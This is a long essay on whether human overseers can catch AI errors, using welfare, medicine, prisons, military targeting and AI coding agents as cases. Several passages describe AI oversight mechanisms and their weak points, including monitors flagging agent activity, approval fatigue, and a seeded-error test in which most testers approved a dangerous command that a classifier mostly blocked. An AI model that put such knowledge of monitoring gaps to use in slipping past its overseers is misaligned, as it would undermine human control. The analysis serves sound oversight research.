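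The auditor should also plant errors where real ones arise. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, of which staff review about 50. Giving those staff a planted error directly would measure how well they judge what reaches them, but it would not detect errors that the monitors never flag or that automated filters remove before anyone looks. Likewise, in the welfare office, the auditor should alter the claim before the AI system processes it, so that the test covers the whole process.

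A failed test doesn't by itself show a lack of competence. The auditor could return the missed files to the officer a week later, one at a time and with a warning that each contains a mistake. If the officer finds most of the mistakes, the likely problem is attention or workload, and another course on disability law would be a waste of money. If the officer still can't find them, even with plenty of time, the office needs better training or different staff.

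### What licences can and cannot test

The World Economic Forum article objects that a right to intervene doesn't give anyone the ability to see when to use it. This is a fair criticism of Articles 14 and 26 as they stand. It is less convincing as a claim about law in general, because licensing rules already require pilots and reactor operators to pass tests of their ability.

Gan and Gan report that American reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming their duties. Operators also practise responding to specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary, and take an annual operating test, which anyone who can't recognise a fault should fail. These rules require competence as well as formal control, but whether the required practice preserves enough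 skill is a separate question.

The consequence of failure is as important as the test. A reactor operator who fails can't carry on as before, whereas the AI Act doesn't specify what happens when an overseer is found to miss half the errors. A regulator could require the welfare office to limit the AI system to simple claims until enough officers have passed. Unlike Aghion and Tirole's principal, the office would then have a reason to pay for practice, because it would lose money if it let its officers' skills decline.

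Such rules need not be very expensive. In Gan and Gan's example, one rule requires staff to be able to detect at least half of all errors whenever the automated checker is unavailable. An organisation with a weaker checker already keeps enough skill to comply, so the rule adds no cost. With the best checker, the rule adds about 15% to the combined cost of errors and maintaining skill. These figures depend on assumed values, but they suggest that the law would matter most where the AI is best, because those organisations would otherwise keep the least skill.

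Licensing depends on examiners who know the right answers. Engineers understand a reactor well enough to simulate a leak and say what the operator should have done. Experienced caseworkers can likewise say how most disability claims should have been decided, at least while some of them still assess claims by hand. Critics such as Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, warn that oversight rules can create an illusion of control. This danger is greatest where there are no examiners who know the right answers.

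The ministry's economists could take a similar test on old budgets, since one new budget a year would provide too few cases. An examiner could plant a wrong coefficient or leave out a region's debts. But the examiner can only plant flaws that some human expert understands. If the AI system's formula fails because of a relationship that no economist has noticed, the economists could pass the test every year and still advise the minister to sign.

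## The view that case-by-case human review gives false assurance

Some critics believe that a signature from someone who cannot judge a decision may do more harm than no signature. They would rather examine a whole system before anyone uses it than have an officer check its decisions one by one. They accept that the benefits officer may catch some errors. But a city that expects officers to catch errors has less reason to ask whether it should use the system at all.

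### What 41 policies had in common

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty-three are laws or bills, eight are policy guidance, and ten concern controversial American tools that predict risk in criminal justice or child protection. Green found the documents by searching for recent legislation on AI and privacy, reading academic papers and news stories, and looking up what the tools' suppliers and managers had published. Green then sorted them by the main principle behind each.

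| Approach | Documents | What it asks for | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A person takes part in the decision or can review it afterwards | Token involvement is enough to satisfy the wording |
| Emphasise human discretion | 14 | A person may depart from the algorithm's advice | People often depart from it in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | A person understands the algorithm, can overrule it and weighs other information | None of the documents defines "meaningful", and explanations and training do too little |

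These numbers don't show how common each approach is worldwide. All ten documents about the American tools emphasise discretion, and Green chose those tools because they were controversial. The survey also predates the final AI Act. Still, its categories fit some newer laws well. Britain's 2025 test of "meaningful human involvement", for example, belongs with the third approach.

Green concludes that the policies share two flaws. The first is that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Green bases this on experiments in which people followed bad recommendations and overrode good ones. The second is that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and avoid responsibility for the results.

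If reviewers caught nearly every error, the second flaw would be less serious, but Green argues that it would remain. An officer who corrects every wrong award still has no say in whether the city should search claimants' bank records to calculate awards.

### How a promise of review can do harm

A promise of human review can leave people worse off even if the reviewers catch some errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that a city's caseworkers get 60 claims in 1,000 wrong when they decide by hand, and an AI system would get 90 wrong. The council would reject the system on those figures, but the supplier promises that officers will review every recommendation and catch half of the errors, which would leave 45. The council approves the system because of this promise. The officers then catch only a tenth of the errors, so claimants receive 81 wrong decisions in every 1,000, which is 21 more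 than before.

This happens only if the council would have rejected the system without the promise. Green's evidence on that point mostly concerns how organisations defend their algorithms. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When the public raised concerns, the service called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that a person would review. This shows that officials use human review to answer criticism, but they might have kept the algorithm anyway.

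Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about the phrase "human in the loop" in *Humanwashing*. They compare its use to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. In a robot's control loop, sensors show the controller what each instruction has done. Decision systems usually have no such feedback. A benefits officer who refuses a claim may never learn whether the claimant was too ill to work, so describing the officer as "in the loop" suggests more control than the officer has.

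Promising that a person will review each decision can also weaken scrutiny of a system's design. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the use of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias, but allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

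Green finds this contradictory because judges have no reason to use the scores if they can't change sentences, and if the scores can change sentences, the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough. Green overstates the contradiction, since a score that made no difference to one sentence might still properly influence others. But Green is right that telling judges to be careful didn't make COMPAS more accurate.

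Finally, the person who signs off on a decision may take the blame for it. Detroit's police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The system's suppliers blamed the people who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A detective who relies on such a match has done poor work, but the chief and the suppliers had chosen to give the detective the system.

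*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. This protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot, which needed their readings, handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose, which is the wrong response to a stall. The angle became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

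American news reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes and said less about the sensors, which Airbus had begun to replace on that model because of icing, though not yet on that aircraft. Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong after that, only the pilot can have failed. The AI Act's design rules could put the benefits officer in the same position. If the supplier has provided a stop button and a warning about automation bias, an investigator may conclude that only the officer failed.

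Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses in patients, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, investigators had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly in the immediate aftermath of well-publicised accidents, so a slow investigation may protect operators. Elish is also writing about public perceptions, and a court might divide responsibility differently.

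### Institutional oversight

Green's alternative, institutional oversight, requires an agency to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency first writes a report explaining why the algorithm is appropriate, with evidence that any proposed human review works. It then publishes the report, and can't use the algorithm until the public or an elected body has reviewed and approved it.

The welfare office would first check for red lines, meaning uses that no government should allow. Green supports a ban on police facial recognition, for example, because better accuracy wouldn't remove the objection. Recommending disability awards probably doesn't cross a red line, but the city might prohibit searching claimants' social media for signs of fraud.

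Next, the office would consider how much discretion each part of the decision requires and how far it can trust the system. Green counts a system as trustworthy only if it passes rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness and its code, training data and development are open to inspection. A trustworthy system can handle most of the decision-making where decisions follow fixed rules. People should decide alone where discretion matters and the system is untrustworthy. In cases between these two, people should decide by default, with help from the system only where research shows a benefit. The office might therefore let the system work out whether a claimant has paid enough contributions, but leave officers to judge how two moderate illnesses affect someone's ability to work.

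The office would then test the officers and the system together. Green suggests starting with quick, inexpensive experiments on members of the public to reveal problems, then repeating them with practitioners. Suppose a panel of experienced caseworkers agrees on the right answers to 1,000 old claims. Officers alone get 60 wrong, the system alone 40, and officers using the system 45. Officers make fewer errors with the system, so the office has a case for adopting it. But the system does slightly better alone, so the office can't present the officers' review as protection against its errors. It would need another reason to keep the officers, such as giving claimants a chance to explain their circumstances to a person.

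The report would also explain how the office will monitor the arrangement after adoption. Green recommends tracking overrides to check for racial disparities and watching whether staff still feel responsible for their decisions.

In the second stage, the city council would discuss the published report at an open meeting and vote on it. Green takes this procedure from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology. State and federal agencies could instead publish a proposal, invite comments and explain how the final version responds to them, as they already do with new regulations.

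If the system later refused claims wrongly, the public could hold to account the people who adopted and approved it, as well as the officer who signed the letters. Publication would also let outsiders find problems earlier. The statisticians who offered to review Ofqual's grading algorithm could have criticised a public report without signing a non-disclosure agreement.

### Approving only the critical steps

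Another way to avoid token review is to ask for human approval less often. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January, takes this approach to AI agents. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of everything agents do "impractical at scale". It recommends human approval for:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
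- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently or making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- anything else for which the user wants to give approval, such as purchases above a certain amount.

The rest of the time, technical limits reduce the harm an agent can do. An organisation can give the agent only the access it needs, make it follow a fixed procedure, and run risky tasks in an environment cut off from other systems. IMDA expanded this advice in a revised version in May. For instance, organisations should block an agent's access to a forbidden tool instead of just telling the agent not to use it. If an agent needs approval and nobody is available to give it, the default should be to refuse.

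The revised framework describes how Dayos, an automation company, sorts its IT requests by how much harm an error could do, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution and a qualified engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

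The welfare office would find it harder to draw these lines. Every award leads to a payment, and every refusal is a high-stakes decision, so if the office read IMDA's list literally, all forty files would go back to the officer. The office might instead let the system make routine awards and require approval only for refusals and reductions. If ten of the forty files needed approval, an officer with seven hours a day would have 42 minutes for each, instead of about ten minutes. The software could hold every refusal letter until the officer had signed it, and stop processing claims if the share of refusals suddenly rose. But nobody would check the routine awards individually, and an overpayment can become a debt that the claimant struggles to repay.

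Reducing the number of approvals doesn't give overseers the competence they lack. The finance minister already has only one critical decision to make and still can't judge it. In its revision, IMDA recognises part of this problem and advises organisations to make sure that overseers have enough subject expertise to evaluate what the agent does. The framework can't compel them to do so because compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, though organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions.

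### Whether the gap only moves up a level

Both alternatives depend on the competence of whoever approves the system or decides which steps need approval. City councillors may know less about disability claims than the benefits officer, and less about AI than the supplier. The welfare office, which wants to use the system, writes the report on it. Councillors who can't tell a good report from a bad one are in the position of Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, and may approve whatever the office proposes. The council's vote could then give the public the same false assurance as the officer's signature.

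Supporters of institutional oversight can reply that it is easier to equip people for one slow decision than for thousands of quick ones. An officer who signs forty files a day for 220 days a year signs 8,800, and spending five more minutes on each would take more than 730 hours. Four specialists could use those hours to test the system for over a month before the council voted.

The specialists would also have an easier question than the officer, who has to decide whether a particular claimant qualifies. They would estimate how often the system is wrong, using a sample of old claims. Councillors don't need to follow the statistics themselves if independent experts have checked them and can object in public. Before adoption, the city still has caseworkers who can assess claims by hand, so the council can reject the system without leaving claims unassessed.

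I find this reply convincing for a system like the welfare office's, but only if the system changes little after the vote. Suppose the council's review takes six months and the supplier updates the system every two. By the time of the vote, the office would want to use a version three updates newer than the one the specialists tested. IMDA had to revise its own framework within four months. The council could insist on the tested version, but then claimants would miss out on improvements and the office on security fixes. It could instead require a new review only for major changes, and IMDA advises organisations in its revision to define in advance what triggers one. But the supplier may be the only one who can recognise a major change.

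The reply also depends on the council having few systems to consider. The council can give a thorough hearing to one system a year, but if the city adopts forty, the councillors will have much the same problem as an officer with forty files. This may be why Green would apply the process only to high-stakes uses.

Refusing also becomes harder once the experienced caseworkers have left, because voting to stop the system could then delay benefits for thousands of people.

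Finally, outside experts can help only if they understand the system better than the people they advise, and there may be no such experts on the minister's budget formula. A public hearing could establish what people want from the budget and which risks they would accept, but not whether the formula works.

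## Do overseers catch the errors they are there to catch?

A council might adopt an AI system on the assumption that its officers will catch half the errors. That assumption can be tested, and researchers have measured the catch rate for several kinds of overseer, with very different results. In one recent test, programmers stopped about one dangerous command in seven, but staff at an American child-protection hotline often made the right decision when the risk score they were shown was wrong.

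### Doctors with a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The physicians read beforehand that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its answers so that it got steadily worse. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. As a further clue to the malfunction, the researchers paired each of the last ten sounds with the visual trace of a different recording.

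With this advice, the physicians classified 81% of the first ten recordings correctly, but only 58% of the last ten. Half the recordings were normal, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. Anyone who had worked out what was happening could have scored 100% on the last ten by always contradicting the advice. Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians reported that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

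Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's. In the last block, this group got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had expected the requirement to help, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend this kind of friction. The group's initial answers were about as accurate at the end of the session as at the beginning, so on balance these physicians were replacing correct answers with wrong ones. Their confidence in their initial answers also fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves when they should have doubted the system.

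The physicians also lowered accuracy while the AI was working well. In the first block they scored 81%, while the AI alone would have scored 90%. To score 81%, they must have rejected between 10% and 21% of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught its one mistake. By the earlier arithmetic for a veto, even catching that mistake every time would make up for rejecting only about 11% of the correct answers.

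Eighteen of the "physicians" were final-year medical students, though experience made no measurable difference to the results. The participants had no patient to examine, and few real systems would collapse this completely within 40 cases. But they worked in a quiet room and could replay each recording as often as they liked, advantages most hospital doctors can't expect.

### What an approval rate leaves out

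Few organisations run trials like this. Most have only their overseers' approval rate, which is usually close to 100%. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, by default asked all its users for permission before it ran commands. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls the loss of attention that Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue".

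Many users probably clicked without reading. But most of the commands were probably harmless, so an alert user would have approved nearly all of them too.

Suppose two welfare offices each process 10,000 claims, and officers in each office override the AI system 100 times. Both offices have an override rate of 1%.

| | Officers approve | Officers override |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is right** | North: 9,885; South: 8,910 | North: 5; South: 90 |
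| **The system is wrong** | North: 15; South: 990 | North: 95; South: 10 |

The northern system made 110 errors, and the officers caught 95 of them. The southern system made 1,000 errors, and the officers caught ten, as many as they would have caught by overriding one file in a hundred at random. The override rate is the same for both offices because it counts every override in the right-hand column, whether or not the system was wrong. To tell the offices apart, an auditor also needs to know how often the system was wrong and how many of those errors the officers overrode.

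The auditor could find out with two small checks. Rechecking the overrides would show that 95 of the north's 100 and ten of the south's 100 were justified. A random sample of 100 approved claims from each would contain about ten errors in the south and most likely none in the north. Both checks require someone who can tell a right award from a wrong one.

Anthropic ran a seeded-error test on permission requests. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after testers had answered 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which Anthropic was about to make the default in place of manual approval, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

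Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they stopped just six of the 116 commands it let through. If the testers' successes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16, so they seem to have been worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed.

The testers had no code of their own at stake. Anthropic published the result in support of a change to its product, and didn't give the share of safe commands that the classifier blocked in the same test. Users of Claude Code do reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, perhaps because plans come up less often and matter more to them. But a user may reject a plan that contains no error, just because they want something else.

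### Older cases from public services

Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people, and staff overrode it in just under one case in 100, according to early statistics in *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decisions. Staff lacked time and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% concluded that the system should change. Staff are therefore unlikely to have thought that 99% of its results were right.

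Poland scrapped the system in 2019. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) later identified four kinds of factor that shaped how caseworkers oversaw it: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Earlier research had concentrated on people's cognitive limits, an approach that would have missed caseworkers' fear of their supervisors.

In Catalonia, prisons use a tool called RisCanvi to rate the risk that inmates will reoffend, and staff known as validators decide the final rating. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* quotes an official who says validators keep the tool's rating in at least 95% of cases. According to figures from 2014, RisCanvi had given a medium or high rating to 77% of the inmates who went on to reoffend, but also to 43% of those who didn't, and 82% of its warnings proved wrong.

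These figures imply that about 110 of every 1,000 inmates reoffended. The tool missed about 25 of them and flagged about 383 inmates who did not reoffend, so about 408 ratings were wrong. Validators change at most 50 ratings in 1,000, so they can't have corrected more than about an eighth of these errors.

But nobody could have spotted most of these errors at the time, because an inmate with a one-in-five chance of reoffending may deserve a medium rating and still probably won't reoffend. Following the tool may also have been sensible. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), which tested a machine-learning version of it, found that people predicted reoffending more accurately with its support. Martínez Cristóbal, who studied RisCanvi and a Spanish police tool, nevertheless argues that such systems have led professionals to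 disregard their own judgement. The prison department has updated RisCanvi since 2014, partly to reduce false alarms, but outside auditors were still calling for an evaluation of the current models ten years later, as Euronews (2024) reported.

The time an overseer spends on each case can reveal more than the approval rate, because some checks need a minimum amount of time. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military had used to identify targets for assassination in Gaza (Fortune, 2024). One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (Longreads, 2024). The military responded that analysts must conduct independent examinations to verify targets (quoted in The Conversation). *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British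 defence think tank RUSI, says such hurried checks are probably due to automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve large numbers of targets.

If the source is right, even the best analyst could not have reviewed the intelligence behind a target in that time. But this is one person's account of the early stages of the war, and others may have taken longer.

### Staff who resisted wrong scores

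Staff at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. Some of the highest-risk calls also carried a "mandatory" label, which meant staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation. A software fault then made some of the scores wrong.

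*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this rare chance to study what trained staff do with wrong scores in real work. It compared the score displayed for each call with a recalculated, correct score. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, but around 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were usually sound, since the county took on the family's case in more than half of the investigated calls with understated scores in this range, compared with 15% for the other calls.

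Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label and 57% of those given it by mistake. Most of the errors were small. The "right" score is also only what the model would have produced without the fault, which may not match the family's actual situation.

The staff apparently corrected for many wrong scores without discovering the fault that caused them. Deciding one case well is different from noticing that the system has broken down, and an organisation that needs both may have to assign the second task to someone who sees the results in bulk. Schlicker and colleagues make a similar suggestion about hospitals and AI suppliers, which can track shifts across thousands of patients.

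De-Arteaga and colleagues think the Allegheny staff did well partly because they could still consult the call and the county's records, which held the correct information even when the score didn't reflect it. The staff also had time to look, and had learned to make these decisions before the score existed. The study can't show how much each of these factors mattered, or whether people who joined after 2016 would do as well.

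### Radiologists who screen with AI

A Swedish trial produced the most encouraging result from a large public service. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The AI also helped the radiologists spot cancers in the images.

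Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. Both methods cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the improvement did not come from recalling more healthy women. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* summarises earlier results from the same trial, in which radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

The gain for patients is less certain than these percentages suggest. They give the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those diagnosed by the end of the following two years or the next screening. Between screenings, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Combining these rates with the percentages gives about 6.4 cancers found at screening per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. For every seven extra cancers found at screening, only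 about one fewer was diagnosed afterwards. Some of the others might otherwise have been diagnosed after the follow-up ended, or never.

The trial also can't show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists caught, because no group had its mammograms read by the AI alone. It does show that a health service can hand over part of a task without reducing its experts to approving the AI's decisions. A radiologist still looked at every image, and the AI helped decide which ones warranted a second radiologist.

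### People with AI compared with AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked small samples by hand. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, a medium-sized effect by convention. But in the 171 results from experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

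Their 2024 review, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found the same pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the result in that review depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. The combination beat the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, but adding the person made the results worse by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* applies this to medicine, arguing that physicians who oversee AI may make care worse where AI alone consistently outperforms them.

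A benefits officer may slightly lower average accuracy and still prevent the rare error that would make someone lose their home. We can't tell whether that trade is worthwhile from average accuracy on ordinary cases. These results are therefore a strong argument for removing the officer once the AI system becomes better at assessing claims only if average accuracy is all that matters. Few of these experiments also resemble an office in which the same person reviews files for years.

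The experiments may also have given overseers little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 review. Participants in a typical study did about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers had been right. Only ten studies gave any participants that feedback.

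| | Participants learned the right answers | They didn't |
|---|---|---|
| **All studies** | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| **Studies in which the AI explained its answers** | +0.30 | −0.31 |

The figures measure, in standard deviations, how much better or worse the combination did than its better member. Only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero. Together, the four figures suggest that an explanation helps people who can find out whether it was right and misleads people who can't. None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so something else about them might account for the difference. The welfare office could still easily try the idea by sending officers the outcome of every appeal against a decision they signed, although they would learn only about decisions that claimants had contested, and not about mistaken awards.

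### What seems to help overseers

Independent information probably helps overseers most. The Allegheny staff could compare the score with records that the software had misread. The physicians could only replay a recording, and had no pulse or medical history to check when they disagreed with the AI. A benefits officer who sees the AI system's summary of a medical letter, but not the letter itself, has less to check against than either group.

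The order of work seems to matter less. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when clinician and AI worked one after the other. Together with the heart-sound trial, this suggests that making officers write down their own answer first may achieve little if they have no sound basis for it. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments.

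Skill offers some protection against accepting an AI's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones, who still got most of these cases wrong. These radiologists had kept reading mammograms themselves, which may not be true of experts who hand that work to AI for years.

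More time per case would have helped the Polish staff, but probably not the programmers. Reading one command takes seconds, but the programmers had already handled fifty requests before it, so fewer requests would help them more than longer pauses.

Finally, an officer needs no special skill to question some errors, such as a 70-year-old claimant's age recorded as 7. Other errors are harder to see. If two moderate illnesses are weighted wrongly, the award still looks ordinary. In the Catalan prisons, the evidence that a rating was wrong didn't exist until years after the validator had confirmed it. And overseers who have stopped reading will miss even obvious errors, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

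### A study for one office

The welfare office can't use results from doctors in Germany or programmers in a test environment to judge how well its own officers perform. The most direct test for rubber-stamping is to vary the quality of the recommendations at random and see whether the approval rate changes. A software fault in Allegheny County accidentally created similar conditions.

The office could pick 200 incoming claims at random and have experienced caseworkers decide them without seeing the AI system's recommendations. An auditor would then attach a wrong recommendation to 100 of the claims, chosen at random, and the correct one to the other 100. The officers would receive all 200 among their normal claims over several weeks. The office would base its letters to claimants on the caseworkers' decisions, so the planted errors would not affect them.

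Suppose the officers review 100 wrong recommendations and 100 correct ones, and override 30 of the wrong ones and five of the correct ones. The difference of 25 percentage points measures how much they respond to errors. It would be zero if they approved every recommendation. The margin of error is about 10 points either way, so the office would know that its officers were catching some errors but would have only a rough idea of how many.

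The office could use the same method to find out what would help officers catch errors. It could choose officers at random and halve the workload of some, give others the original medical letters, and tell a third group how their earlier decisions had turned out. To test separately whether anyone notices a breakdown in the system, the auditor could spend one week mixing in a batch of old claims with mostly wrong recommendations, and record how long it took an officer to report a problem.

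Testing whether claimants are better off with the officers than without them requires a much larger study, because the answer depends on the errors the system makes by itself. If it gets 2% of claims wrong, 100 unaltered claims would contain about two errors. A sample of 5,000 would contain about 100, enough to compare the number of errors before and after the officers' review. Two caseworkers who each decided 20 claims a day would need about six months to work out the right answers for the whole sample.

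## Does the skill to judge survive once the work is handed over?

Hotline staff in Allegheny County could resist wrong risk scores partly because they had learned to assess calls before the scores existed. An overseer who leaves the work to an AI system for years may lose that kind of judgement, and the next overseer may never acquire it.

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling from two other risks. Never-skilling means never developing a skill because AI does the work that would have taught it. Mis-skilling means learning a skill wrongly by absorbing the AI's mistakes. The benefits officer risks deskilling, and a recruit who joins after the system arrives risks never-skilling. If the recruit learns what a fair award is from the system's recommendations, and the system undervalues combinations of moderate illnesses, the recruit will probably undervalue them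 too.

An office can also lose its competence without anyone forgetting anything. If twenty officers can assess a claim by hand and two of them retire each year, the office will have no one left who can do it after ten years.

### Experts who stop practising

The most direct evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy. Doctors inspect the bowel through a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they worked with or without AI depending on the date. Over about three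 months, they found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it.

Noticing an adenoma resembles noticing an error, so the result bears on oversight more directly than a loss of dexterity would. But the clinics' workload also changed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, which raised the number of colonoscopies from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload might explain the drop. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

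The patients differed somewhat in age and sex, but the drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for this. They had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that detection of advanced adenomas did not significantly decline, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

In colonoscopies with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI, though that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps they had lost more skill than the AI could make up for. But a heavier workload or a different mix of patients would also have lowered detection rates after AI was introduced, whether or not it was switched on.

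Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have changed their habits without losing any skill. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance* describes an experiment in which people solved maths problems with an AI assistant for about ten minutes. After losing it, they solved about 20% fewer problems than people who had never had it, and gave up twice as often. Ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to do maths, so they had probably become less willing to try. The Polish doctors may similarly have got used to waiting for the AI's marker. In a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may move their attention to other parts of the examination, which does harm only if nobody preserves the skills they need when the AI fails.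 Budzyń and colleagues, replying to this and other letters, call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials.

A Norwegian trial followed in June 2026. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors work first without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 colonoscopies, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

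| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| **Less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, though, the margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, slightly smaller than the Polish fall. These doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were still learning throughout the trial, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

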